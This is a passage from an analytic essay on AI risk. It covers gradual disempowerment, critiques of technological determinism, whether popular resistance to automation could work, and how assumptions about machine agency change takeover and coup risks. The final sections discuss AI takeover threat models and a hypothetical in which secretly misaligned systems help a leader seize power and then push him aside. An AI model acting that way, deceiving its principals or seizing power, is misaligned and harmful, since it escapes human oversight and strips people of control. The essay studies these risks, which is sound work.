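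The objection is largely right. Most people could be disempowered even if the machines had no aims of their own. But for everyone to lose influence, including those who own and command the AI, the systems would probably have to fail their owners too, or competition would have to be so fierce that even a handful of powerful people couldn't agree to limit it. The gradual account still adds to the theory of coups, because a small elite could end up with all the power without anyone having plotted to seize it.

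One possible remedy is to give everybody a personal AI agent that faithfully represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply by one of the people behind the original paper, says this would help a little. But companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its human lawyers. A person with a cheap model might have no such chance against a company with the most expensive one. A company can also make thousands of its agents share information and follow one plan, while citizens' agents would all have different instructions. The essay concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to protecting their power.

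### Jedlička's objection: people fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He criticizes these scenarios for technological determinism. In its strong form, this is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In a weaker form, society also influences technology, but technology is still the main cause.

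The evidence for the charge is how the scenarios use feedback. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, lost jobs weaken people's political influence, which makes it easier to automate more jobs. All the feedback makes things worse, and Jedlička asks why none of it works the other way, with lost jobs leading to protests and then to laws that slow automation. People appear in these scenarios as "relatively static onlookers". The scenarios also describe much the same process everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently.

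Jedlička explains the role of human choice with an image from the historian Alex Roland's work on military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People act both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. Those who want to adopt it may also pay others to invent it. For example, an army that wants a new weapon funds the research, and the researchers come to depend on the army. On this view, "AI replaced the workers" leaves out both the people who paid for the models and the people who decided to use them.

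Workers have long resisted machines. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on how studios use AI. Jedlička imagines a future society split between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and an opposition of people it has harmed. Jedlička notes that whether AI caused layoffs matters less for mobilising people against them than whom the public holds responsible. Workers who blame a machine rather than their employer may see nobody to bargain with or picket.

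The expectation of powerful AI could have larger effects than the AI itself. The "technological singularity" is a supposed threshold beyond which AI improves too fast for people to follow. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause because they expect this threshold. The reaction must go beyond ordinary protest and be strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI. It resembles a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail and so make it fail, except that a social singularity could prevent the event people expect.

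Some of the necessary alarm already exists. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, described rapidly spreading fears of a technology that still seemed underwhelming in daily use. But fear alone does not produce organised opposition. In February 2026, Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argued that the political left, which one might expect to lead opposition to mass replacement of workers, had largely refused to engage seriously with AI.

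### Whether resistance would work

The charge of determinism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues warn about what will happen if nobody acts, which is different from predicting that nobody will. They also suggest ways of slowing the process, although they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Jedlička makes a stronger point in saying that a scenario needs some account of why resistance fails.

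People could strike, but a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and replacing them with AI removes that need. In the tax example, a strike costs the government 40% of its revenue while most people still have jobs and little reason to stop work, but only 5% by the time they have strong reason to. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about coups, warning that a regime with AI workers could wait out strikes and civil disobedience. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers the slowness of the process as reassurance, because it should give people time to understand what is happening and respond. But if people lose leverage as fast as they gain understanding, they may be unable to respond by the time they know how.

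People would also have to act together, often across borders. A country that restricts AI on its own may lose business, and may fear losing wars. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by others, so more competition between states speeds adoption. On this view, a government can still choose whether to go through Roland's door, but it will feel that it has little choice if it expects its rival to go through. This kind of determinism requires only that people respond sensibly to what they expect others to do, not that technology has a logic of its own.

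The historical cases give some reason to expect resistance to AI, but they are little evidence of whether resistance succeeds when the other side can manage without the people resisting. In nearly all of them, those people were still needed. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Later generations of factory workers did better with unions and votes, but the factories couldn't run without them.

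Historians could test this more directly by examining what happened to ordinary people's rights when a government stopped needing their work or money, such as when oil revenue replaced taxes or small professional armies replaced mass conscription. If rights usually survived, laws and habits protect people better than Kulveit and colleagues fear. If rights usually shrank, historians could check whether people who had already won strong institutions kept more of them. Researchers could also compare technologies that societies have held back, such as human cloning, with those they haven't, to see how far military and commercial rivalry explains the difference.

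Jedlička concedes that authorities may suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, that warnings may go unheeded, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. The critique therefore shows that the path is unlikely to be smooth, not that it is safe. These concessions also make the idea of a social singularity hard to test. A backlash that redirects AI would confirm it, but even twenty years without one wouldn't refute it, because the backlash might still be to come. Conflict is also dangerous because it gives a frightened government another reason to replace its police and soldiers with machines that obey.

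### How far institutions set the pace

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) also objects to technological determinism, but it looks at organisations rather than protest. It sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to using it seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's harshest critics make the same assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing down the technology. Others take only the obstacles seriously and treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

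Kapoor and colleagues regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of progress in the models. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

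If they are right, there are more obstacles to a sudden takeover, and societies have longer to prepare for the other dangers, though this helps only if they use the time. The gradual account is less affected because it describes institutions adopting AI one decision at a time, which could take fifty years as easily as five.

Wanting institutions to stay in charge can also conflict with wanting them to move faster. Some of what slows an institution down is the need for people's agreement, such as that of a doctor who can refuse to enrol patients in a dangerous trial, or a clerk who can query an unlawful order. Reformers who remove such people to speed things up may also remove a check on power. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and call society's resilience to harm the most neglected. This is sensible for misuse and accidents, which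 resilient institutions can survive, but it is less clear how an institution can become resilient to harm caused by its own leaders.

### Which risks depend on machine agency

People who think machine agency is overstated may mean that AI systems have no aims of their own, or that they can't do much without human help. These two claims have different consequences for risk.

If AI systems are highly capable but never pursue ends that people didn't give them, the risk shrinks most for misaligned takeover and for the version of gradual disempowerment in which even the owners of AI lose control. Misuse stays about as dangerous as before, because the attacker already supplies the aim. Most people could still lose their influence gradually, since that depends on AI replacing them. The risk of a coup grows, because a perfectly obedient system will never refuse an order. Plotters might otherwise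 hesitate to rely on AI that could have plans of its own. Davidson and colleagues consider a coup in which secretly misaligned systems help the leader win and then push him aside.

If AI systems also need constant human help, almost all of these risks shrink. Engineers can stop an army of robots that can't operate without them, and an employer whose AI agents need close supervision still needs people to supervise them. Some misuse would remain, since a skilled person can do a lot of harm with a system that does only part of the work. This second claim, that AI systems need constant help, is the more reassuring one, but it depends on what AI can do, so it may not stay true.

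Overstating machine agency can create danger. A government that mainly fears rogue AI might bring all advanced development into one secure national project overseen by a few trusted people. Davidson and colleagues think a single project significantly raises the risk of a coup, and they advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Centralising may be worth the added risk of a coup if the threat of an AI takeover is real. Otherwise, the government will have given a few people exclusive control of the country's most powerful AI for little gain in safety.
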